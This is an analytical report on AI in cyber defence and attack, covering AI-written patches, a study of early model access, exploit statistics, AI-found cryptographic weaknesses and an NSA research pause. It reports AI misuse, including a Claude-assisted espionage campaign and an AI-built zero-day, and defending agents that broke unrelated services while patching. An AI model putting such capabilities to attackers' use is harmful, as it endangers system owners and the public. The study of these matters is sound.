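Google DeepMind built its agent CodeMender mainly to write patches. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. The agent can use a second model to check whether changed code still does the same job, and it revises the patch if the check fails. At the time, people reviewed every patch before it went to a project, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

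In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to its OSS-Fuzz service. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, explain that maintainers of C and C++ projects can receive a proposed patch along with the report of a memory flaw. Each report starts with a crash that the service has reproduced, so almost none are false alarms. The system withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

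Before sending a patch, Google checks that the program compiles, no longer crashes on the test input and still passes its functional tests. In PatchBench, agents' faulty patches passed similar checks, so the review by Google's engineers matters. Google calls that review a temporary measure for the trial period. If it ends before the automatic checks improve, maintainers will have to catch more of the plausible but wrong patches themselves. Kilian and Ingram don't report how many patches maintainers have accepted.

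*Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google also began offering CodeMender to paying customers that month. That version uses an isolated environment, managed by the customer, to test whether a flaw can be exploited. The test helps the customer decide what to fix first, but doesn't show that a fix is complete.

Companies can patch their own code more easily, because the people who review a change can ask the people who wrote the original. For Chrome, Google has one agent propose several fixes and another criticize them, in a loop that imitates ordinary code review. Other agents write tests, and developers then review the result. According to SecurityWeek, Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google can also decide when users get the fixes, and Android Authority's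 *Google is rebuilding Chrome security using AI to catch hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company is trying out two security releases a week.

The Claude Security customers whose patches make up Anthropic's count of 2,100 were in the same position. OpenAI has a comparable product, Codex Security, which the Patch the Planet engineers use. OpenAI's announcement of that program doesn't give a separate figure for Codex Security's patches.

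None of these counts shows how many patches were correct. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) points out that Google published no figure for Chrome fixes that it had to withdraw or that broke something else. Without that figure, the count of 1,072 fixes measures only speed. A low rate of withdrawn patches over several months would be much better evidence that AI-written patches can be trusted, and companies that patch their own products are best placed to publish that rate.

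Reviewers may also reject a patch that works. The evaluation organization METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to judge 296 AI-written changes, and the maintainers would not have merged many of those that passed the automatic tests. The changes weren't security patches, but someone who has to maintain the code for years can reasonably expect a patch to do more than fix the flaw.

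### Fixed in the main code, missing from the release

A correct patch protects nobody until it reaches the version that people install. Most open-source developers work on a main copy of the code, called the main branch, and periodically publish numbered releases. A project often supports several releases at once, because users such as the scanner manufacturer can't adopt every new feature. When maintainers fix a flaw in the main branch, they also have to copy the fix into each supported release, which is called backporting. If they forget, the flaw stays open in the released version while the fix is publicly visible in the main branch.

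Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched for such omissions and says he found them in many well-known projects (interview in Bressers 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). He estimates that his scans turned up thousands in total. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, since the change often cited a security advisory number.

Nisimi blames the way projects organize their maintenance. Backporting is largely manual because only the maintainers know which releases they still support. Automation takes skill to set up, and small teams tend to spend their time on features instead. Some projects have a label that is supposed to start the backport, but nobody applies it, or it doesn't work properly.

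The patch counts for Glasswing and Patch the Planet don't show how many fixes have reached a release. AI could help find those that haven't, without having to write a difficult patch. Bressers notes that comparing the main branch with released versions, once very hard, is now very easy. A maintainer who ran that comparison before each release would get a short list of missing fixes, most of them already written and reviewed. Attackers can run the same comparison without waiting for the next release.

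## What attackers have done with the same capabilities

Attackers can use AI to look for new flaws, study published patches and find releases that still lack a fix. Knowing this doesn't tell us how often they do so or how much damage results. The ideal study would compare companies that have a powerful defensive model with similar companies that don't. Project Glasswing came close to this, because Anthropic gave some companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview while its terms excluded others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the launch to estimate how early access affected defenders and how attackers responded. It is the best causal evidence so far, though some of its results are much firmer than others.

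### Firms with and without early access

Mosk compared 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms that did not. The 13 were Anthropic, its eleven launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models since September 2025, so none of the comparison firms could join when the project expanded in June. The main analysis covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch.

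The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose disclosures by firms with access triple while those by the comparison firms grow by half. The growth that both groups share presumably has some other cause, so the estimated effect of access is 3 / 1.5, a doubling. Mosk's equation does the same for every firm and month:

log(1 + N) = a + m + β × access

N is the number of flaws that became public in a firm's products that month. The constant a differs by firm, because Microsoft always discloses more than a small router maker. The constant m differs by month and accounts for anything that affects all firms at once. Access is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before. The estimate of β was 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. The average firm with access had disclosed 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this amounts to about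 36 more a month.

High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as flaws that crash the program. The firms seem to have found most of the additional flaws recently. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, whereas releasing an old backlog would have lengthened it.

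This comparison assumes that, without Glasswing, disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups. Mosk found no sign that the growth rates were diverging in the months before access, and no effect in a test that used a false launch date one year earlier. A new Chinese restriction on disclosure in April 2026 would have exaggerated the result if it had reduced disclosures, but Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, and outside researchers received credit for more flaws in Chinese products.

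The comparison firms are still an odd match for Apple and Google. Five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese flaws. The abstract mentions Russian firms, but the nine that were added contributed only ten flaws. When Mosk instead used 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe, the estimated increase was about 40 percent instead of 120, with weaker statistical evidence. That comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June, and the largest increases came later. Timing therefore explains part of the difference, but the 120 percent estimate may also overstate what the model added.

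The model can't directly account for all of the growth either. Credited finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which is the most direct sign that access to Mythos Preview mattered. But finds by outside researchers, who did not have the model, rose from 18 to 54. Outside researchers account for about 42 percent of the raw increase and internal teams for about a third, while the finders of the rest are unknown. Most of the additional outside reports came from people with no credited finds in 2024. If publicly available AI tools helped these newcomers, the same tools were available to attackers.

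Established outside researchers who had worked only on the code of firms with access to the model reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese firms. Mosk warns that part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If these researchers did shift their attention, companies without the model also benefited somewhat from it, because skilled people had more time for their code.

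### The falling share of exploited flaws

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the flaws in these firms' products within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The firms with access disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, so the lower share does not show that defenders prevented two in three attacks.

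The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without customers becoming any safer. Suppose a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14. If a new tool uncovers 2,000 more that no attacker was using, the share drops from 1.4 to 0.5 percent, but customers still face attacks through the same 14. Mosk concludes that such dilution explains the decline, and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established" because only 13 firms had access.

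Most of the decline came from zero-days, which Mosk defines as flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public. Defenders often discover a zero-day by noticing an attack, whereas a model can find flaws by reading code. Adding thousands of flaws found by reading code almost automatically lowers the zero-day share, even if attackers carry on as before.

If defenders are finding flaws before attackers can use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall also, but it has not fallen yet. Mosk points out that before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The firms with access also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

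The finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change rests on little data. Security firms and agencies detect attacks on Chinese products a median of 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the same day for products from the firms with access. Mosk therefore had to rely on the 26 large non-Chinese firms, which limits the period after the launch to flaws published in April and May. At 6.5 a month, that is about 13 exploited flaws. The estimated number exploited within three months was about a third lower than it would otherwise have been, but the margin of error easily includes no change.

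Mosk concludes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. That conclusion is too confident for attacks that began only after disclosure, which are the ones that publishing more flaws would encourage. For those, the paper's standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about three quarters to nearly a tripling.

Other results support the view that attackers had more flaws to exploit but left the additional ones alone. The number of the firms' flaws with public, working exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. The new flaws also scored as dangerous as earlier ones on a widely used system for predicting exploitation. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the few flaws they expect to bring the best return.

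Attackers certainly have no shortage of flaws to exploit. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a roundup of research from around the Black Hat security conference, reports that an AI system at Palo Alto Networks confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects within two months. Nobody had previously reported 99.4 percent of them. If attackers are instead limited by a shortage of skilled labor, AI could remove that limit by doing more of the work. Murphy and Stone expect small companies to become worthwhile targets in this way.

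Attackers also lacked the strongest model during the study. On ExploitBench, a test of developing working exploits in controlled environments, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 21.4. Mosk also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the best Chinese models performed as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore had a head start during the study, and its results may not hold once attackers have comparable models.

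Mosk observes only what firms published. Even a perfect estimate of disclosures would not measure security, which depends on how many flaws remain in the firms' products and whether customers installed the fixes.

### Counting exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group examined flaws in all vendors' products from January 2025 to August 2026 and found more exploitation. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 to 75 between the same periods. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over those eight months of 2026.

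This doesn't contradict Mosk. Google's total covers thousands of vendors, while Mosk compared 13 of them with other large firms. An increase that affected all large firms equally would not appear in Mosk's estimate.

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by July VulnCheck, the company behind the critical audit of Glasswing, had confirmed exploitation of 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery. That is 1.3 percent, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis, concluded that for now frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

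These percentages look comparable, but each has a different basis.

| Source | Flaws covered | What counts as exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | All those disclosed from January to August 2026 | Exploitation that Google recorded in the same period | 0.23% |
| VulnCheck | 1,061 attributed to AI-assisted discovery | Confirmed exploitation in VulnCheck's own catalog | 1.3% |
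| Mosk | Those of firms with access, October 2025 to March 2026 | A listing by VulnCheck or the US government, with first evidence within a month of publication | 1.4% |

In VulnCheck's data, attackers have exploited flaws found by AI at about the same rate as other flaws. The almost sixfold gap between VulnCheck's 1.3 percent and Google's 0.23 percent doesn't show that attackers are more likely to exploit flaws found by AI, because VulnCheck's catalog is much broader. It gained nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 alone, compared with Google's 141 in eight months.

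Even that comparison depends on 14 cases, and with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2 percent. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited one of the 126 CVEs then attributed to Glasswing. A rate of 1.3 percent would produce one or two, so this figure doesn't show that attackers avoid those flaws.

Mosk and Google also define a zero-day differently. Mosk's cutoff for exploitation is the date the flaw became public, and Google's is the date a patch became public. If attackers exploit a flaw a week after it is published and there is still no patch, Google counts it as a zero-day but Mosk does not.

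Google's severity figures may explain why attackers don't favor the flaws that AI finds. More than half of the 141 exploited flaws were high risk, but the flaws that Google considers likely AI discoveries were no more likely than the others to be rated above medium. In both groups, 97 percent were low or medium risk. The likely AI discoveries were more often medium than the others were, at 58 percent compared with 28 percent. Half of them also let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others.

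Google attributes much of the difference in severity to researchers' tendency to use AI on important systems. It also warns that public records undercount vulnerabilities found with AI. CVE entries have no standard label for them, and cloud providers often fix their own services without requesting a CVE. VulnCheck and Google can therefore study only the vulnerabilities that someone chose to publish and credit to AI.

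### Attacks in which AI played a part

Statistics on exploited flaws usually can't show whether the attacker used AI, so the direct evidence comes from individual cases. The best-known early case is from 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. Models have improved a lot since then, so the case is now mainly of historical interest.

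In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The flaw was in a popular open-source system administration tool, and the group planned to attack many targets at once, but errors in their work probably interfered with the plan. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch. Google inferred AI's involvement from characteristic traces in the code, so a count of AI-assisted attacks would miss attackers who remove such traces or leave none.

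In a case from February, attackers exploited a serious flaw that a defender's AI research agent, Hacktron, had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group exploit the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software. Google's account gives no evidence that the attackers used AI. Google treats such cases as an early indicator, not an established trend (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

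By November, Google had become more emphatic. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) says attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks, and presents Google's own AI defense product as the response. Google has unusually good information about attacks, but it also sells defenses against them.

Many intrusions need no software flaw. The research that THE Journal summarizes found that AI was speeding up familiar methods without replacing them. Phishing, stolen passwords and badly configured systems remained central, and problems with identity or access rights featured in 75 percent of completed investigations. Some intruders spread from the first machine they entered to others in less than half an hour. If a criminal uses AI to write a convincing email and then logs in with the password that a victim supplies, the attack won't add to counts of exploited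 vulnerabilities, so those counts could stay flat while AI-assisted crime grows.

### When a fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and open-source projects can't avoid this. Mosk cites 2012 research that found attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure.

AI probably helps attackers by making patches easier to study. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to compare versions of a program, read security announcements and adapt published demonstration code, and may find this easier than discovering zero-days. Google's monthly averages, as reported by Mascellino, fit that explanation. Exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11, so flaws first exploited after a patch was public rose from about 2.5 to 7. But zero-days jumped to 22 in August alone,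 so this pattern may not last.

VulnCheck's data are mixed on whether attackers have become faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the catalog of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 percent. Attackers therefore seem to have sped up mostly after the first month, when careful organizations should already have installed the patch.

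Maintainers can postpone the danger with an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret while the people who need to respond prepare, unless an outsider works out the flaw first. Suppose that the chance of somebody doing so is 1 percent each week. Over an eight-week embargo, the total chance is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10 percent, the total becomes 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. Cutting the embargo to two weeks would bring it down to 19 percent. (The weekly chances are invented.)

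This is the reasoning behind Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that AI agents can turn public clues into exploits. He concludes, according to InfoQ, that open-source projects need to patch and release faster. Anthropic's plan to move to a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws is consistent with that conclusion.

A shorter embargo suits the web shops that use the photograph library, because they update overnight, but it may hurt the hospital. With eight weeks' notice, the scanner's manufacturer could do some of its safety testing before the flaw became public, but with two weeks it would do nearly all of that testing after attackers had seen the patch. Giving more manufacturers early notice would raise the risk of a leak. Short embargoes therefore need to come with temporary protections for slow users, such as blocking the dangerous kind of file before it reaches the scanner.

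Mosk partly measured whether suppliers can produce fixes that quickly, using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and publishes them once a fix is out. Before they had Mythos Preview, the Glasswing firms fixed only 28 percent of the reported flaws within 90 days. Afterwards they were no slower, although they were disclosing far more flaws. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent.

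The companies and projects that package Linux for users kept pace too. Their median time to ship a fix for flaws in the Glasswing firms' products stayed at one day after publication. They can do this so quickly because they often only have to package a fix that somebody else has written.

These results are more encouraging than the figures on Anthropic's dashboard, where most reported flaws had no patch, largely because Mosk's measures cover only publicly disclosed flaws and large vendors with paid staff. The study's estimate of about 470 additional disclosures a month is also small compared with the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing partners had found by late May. Some of the undisclosed flaws may be in cloud services, which the owners can repair without telling anyone, but others may still be unpatched.

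Other research that Mosk cites found that zero-days remain unpatched for a median of 9 days after someone detects an attack, but for 34 days on average, because a few take very long. Customers must then install the patch, and many do so slowly, so an embargo policy based on how fast vendors work would underestimate how long attackers can benefit from a published fix.

### Agents that attack and defend at the same time

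In the DARPA final, no opponent was trying to break into the software while the systems repaired it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches in which AI agents did face such opponents, held on the security training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to defend their own while attacking the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The platform kept checking whether each computer's services still worked and deducted points when they did not.

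Defense did better than attack only when patching at least one flaw was enough to count as success. Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3 percent) patched at least one flaw, while 13 (28.3 percent) got into the opponent's computer, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. The defensive success rate dropped to 23.9 percent when the researchers also required teams to keep every service fully available, and to 15.2 percent when they further required that no intruder got in. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

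The requirement to stay available changed the result because the defending agents often broke things while repairing them. They altered remote-login settings and services that had nothing to do with the flaw. Fourteen of the 25 teams that patched something failed to keep their services fully available. Patches that close a flaw but change what the program does have the same weakness, but here the damage happened on a running system. A hospital can't use a repair that takes the scanner offline during an examination, so the 23.9 percent is closer to the figure it would need than the 54.3 percent.

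This doesn't show that attack and defense were equally strong. With only 46 teams, the true success rate could be up to 22 percentage points higher for break-ins, or up to 14 points higher for defenses that kept services running. The researchers also applied a stricter standard only to defense, while any break-in counted as a successful attack. Only six teams went on to capture the first protected file that proved a deeper intrusion, and only one gained full control of the computer. By the strictest standard for each side, defenders succeeded seven times and attackers once.

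Defenders started with full control of their own computer, while attackers knew only the network address of their target, and the 15-minute matches may be too short for an attack with several steps. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4 is now more than a year old, so the success rates are out of date for both attack and defense. Repeating the contest with current models and longer matches would show whether defenders have learned to make repairs without interrupting the service.

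## Cryptography: finding a weakness before and after deployment

A hospital scanner depends on cryptography in two ways. Encryption scrambles the images the scanner sends to the records system, so that only a computer with the right key can read them. A digital signature on each software update lets the scanner check that the update came from the manufacturer and that nobody altered it. If these protections fail, outsiders can read private data or pass off their own software as the manufacturer's. Paoletto (2026) points out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks need similar protection.

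Such schemes rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest still in use, uses factoring. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for today's computers to recover the primes from a long enough product.

A mistake in the code that implements a cryptographic scheme is an ordinary vulnerability, and a patch removes it. A weakness in the scheme's mathematics affects every correct implementation. Longer keys sometimes restore security. Otherwise people have to replace the scheme, and senders and receivers have to switch together, because a computer that supports only the old scheme can't read messages encrypted with the new one.

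### HAWK, a candidate that never reached users

It is best to find such a weakness before anyone relies on the scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break most of today's signature schemes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had called for proposals in 2022, and HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

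Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in model fees. The one researcher who worked with it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography.

The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Keys twice as long would have restored the intended strength but removed much of HAWK's appeal, which is probably why its designers withdrew it. Anthropic had told them about the attack in June and published it on July 28. They withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's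 *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Because no product used HAWK, nobody had to install a fix, and no stored file or device was at risk. The designers lost years of work and NIST lost a candidate, but NIST publishes proposals so that people can find flaws in them. During an earlier NIST competition, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. If the weakness in HAWK had come to light after manufacturers built the scheme into chips, some might have had to replace those chips.

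Outsiders could also check the result easily. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that when an attack runs in a few hours, its finders can share the code so that anyone can confirm it recovers keys. Anthropic's second result was harder to check. It was an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and would take far too much work for anyone to run. Mythos Preview developed the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to slow cryptography research, as it already slows software repair.

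The AES work also supports the lesson from curl that a search that finds no weakness is little evidence that none exists. At first the model did not work on the problem because it treated an improvement as impossible. It found one only after a researcher insisted that it look for new ideas.

### The factoring records and 1024-bit keys

RSA, unlike HAWK, protects systems in use. Within 16 days in September 2026, engineers using AI coding agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Both companies sell the agents their engineers used, but anyone can verify the results by multiplying the factors.

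Neither record revealed a new weakness in RSA. According to PostQuantum.com, the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. The agents therefore made a known method cheaper to use. The standard estimate for the best published method says that the work of factoring a number n grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

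The table applies that formula to several lengths. It ignores memory and other practical costs, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Length of the number | Public record | Estimated work, with 829 bits as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | 6.7 |
| 1024 bits | None by the end of September 2026 | 200 |
| 2048 bits | None by the end of September 2026 | 230 billion |

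Weis concluded that many organizations with data-center fleets of graphics processors could now break a 1024-bit key. That is plausible, since the job is estimated to be about thirty times as large as one an engineer did with spare machines. A 2048-bit key, the usual minimum for RSA on websites, is about a billion times harder to break than a 1024-bit key, so the records don't threaten it directly.

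US standards ruled out 1024-bit keys for new signatures more than a decade ago, but some older equipment and email systems still use them, even though the remedy is simple. The public records may persuade a few owners to act, while giving attackers little help because the method was already public. Owners who can should skip longer RSA keys and move straight to a scheme that withstands quantum computers, so that they don't have to migrate twice.

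### Why migration takes years

Post-quantum cryptography consists of schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, and NIST has already standardized several. Green considers this an ideal time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world is replacing its older schemes anyway. Willison (2026) quotes his one large reservation: AI might undermine all of cryptography's hard problems at once, leaving nothing to migrate to.

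An organization must first find out where it uses the old schemes, including inside products it bought from others. The US National Security Agency (NSA) then wants it to assess the risks and start with the most urgent replacements. The NSA (2026) warns that hardware can be the slowest part. If a chip in the scanner checks updates with an old signature scheme that nobody can change, a software update won't solve the problem and the hospital may need a new scanner. New equipment should therefore have enough spare memory and processing power to switch schemes later. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), this ability, known as cryptographic agility, has become a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

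As with patches, suppliers will make most of the changes through updates, while companies with homegrown software must migrate it themselves. The NSA's December 2026 guidance is aimed mainly at classified and military systems and their contractors (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but some of the methods it tells operators to remove also secure ordinary websites. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster migration for everyone.

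The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so the data needs protection even before a scheme fails. If the hospital finishes its migration in five years and its patient records must stay secret for thirty, the old encryption has to hold for 35 years, because somebody could copy the last record sent before the switch. If the encryption fails after twenty years, every record copied before the switch becomes readable at least ten years too soon, and no later update can protect those copies. A later failure does less damage to signatures, because a forger in 2046 can't change an update that the scanner installed in 2026.

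In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, warns that a hurried migration could itself take down important systems while it is under way. He fears a version of the Y2K overhaul without the years of planning and testing.

### The reported request for a pause

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic schemes that people now use online. Such weaknesses are present from the time a scheme is designed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards. They are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

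Neither company has named the affected schemes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that British officials agreed there was no immediate threat. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts say that businesses should still move quickly.

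The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to the summary in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied, but Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had held off since October, Google had nearly stopped in November and OpenAI had also paused (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

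Reuters also reported that the NSA had proposed longer-lasting rules. These would require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit the ability of commercial AI users to search for weaknesses in encryption.

In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI describe testing their models' cryptographic abilities as good practice and endorse the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They don't mention a pause, but if Reuters' sources are right, the companies had already stopped at least some of the work when they made that argument.

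### Restricting findings and restricting research

The argument they endorsed comes from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens a deployed scheme, because people need time to assess it and respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because she argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it and that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she benefits commercially when people trust the field, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

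There is a strong case for withholding a method of attack when the scheme is in use. Coordinated disclosure normally gives a software maintainer about 90 days, but moving systems to a new cryptographic scheme can take years. Anthropic could publish everything about HAWK because nobody used it. Publishing as much about a deployed scheme would help attackers long before most owners of affected systems could respond, so Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

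Theft is also the best reason to restrict the research. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause would prevent the theft of discoveries that nobody has made yet. Whether that benefit outweighs the drawbacks of a pause depends on how well the companies guard their results and how close their rivals are to the same discoveries. The public has little evidence on either.

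A weakness is also unlikely to stay secret throughout a slow migration. The lower rate in the earlier embargo example was a 1 percent chance each week that an outsider works out the weakness. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery is about 26 percent over the 30 or so weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own migration, and about 93 percent over five years. The weekly rate is invented, and AI could make it higher. Rediscovery is worth taking seriously because two companies separately found weaknesses, although they haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones.

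Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, has already tried to infer the affected scheme from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singles out. His inference remains unconfirmed. Meanwhile, owners who can't replace everything at once don't know where to start, and independent cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, although they could with HAWK.

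The proposal to give the NSA a first look is also a problem because the agency could use a weakness to gather intelligence, which gives it a reason to keep the weakness secret for longer than defenders would like. Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and wants NIST to speak for the government. Limits on commercial users would also affect defenders, because designers need the same ability that found the flaw in HAWK to test new schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding their own safeguards against attacks on widely used cryptography, and those will need exceptions for vetted researchers. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that companies and independent experts insist research controls would harm national security.

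On the public evidence, Goldwasser is right to distinguish withholding a method from stopping the search for weaknesses. Withholding a method protects people while they migrate, but stopping the search leaves existing weaknesses for someone else to find. System owners could get more help without seeing the method. NIST plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring vulnerable standards, and if it sets a separate date for each scheme, owners will at least know which to replace first.

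## Disease surveillance: noticing an outbreak no one is testing for

Health authorities rarely get to study a new germ before it infects people, so protection depends heavily on noticing the first infections early. Ordinary laboratory tests are of limited help because each is designed to detect a germ that someone has already thought of. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this restriction by reading all the genetic material in a sample. AI can help interpret the large amount of data this produces, but it may also help someone cause an outbreak.

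### How much AI adds to the threat

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with risky laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

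The result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

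Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would have to find or build.

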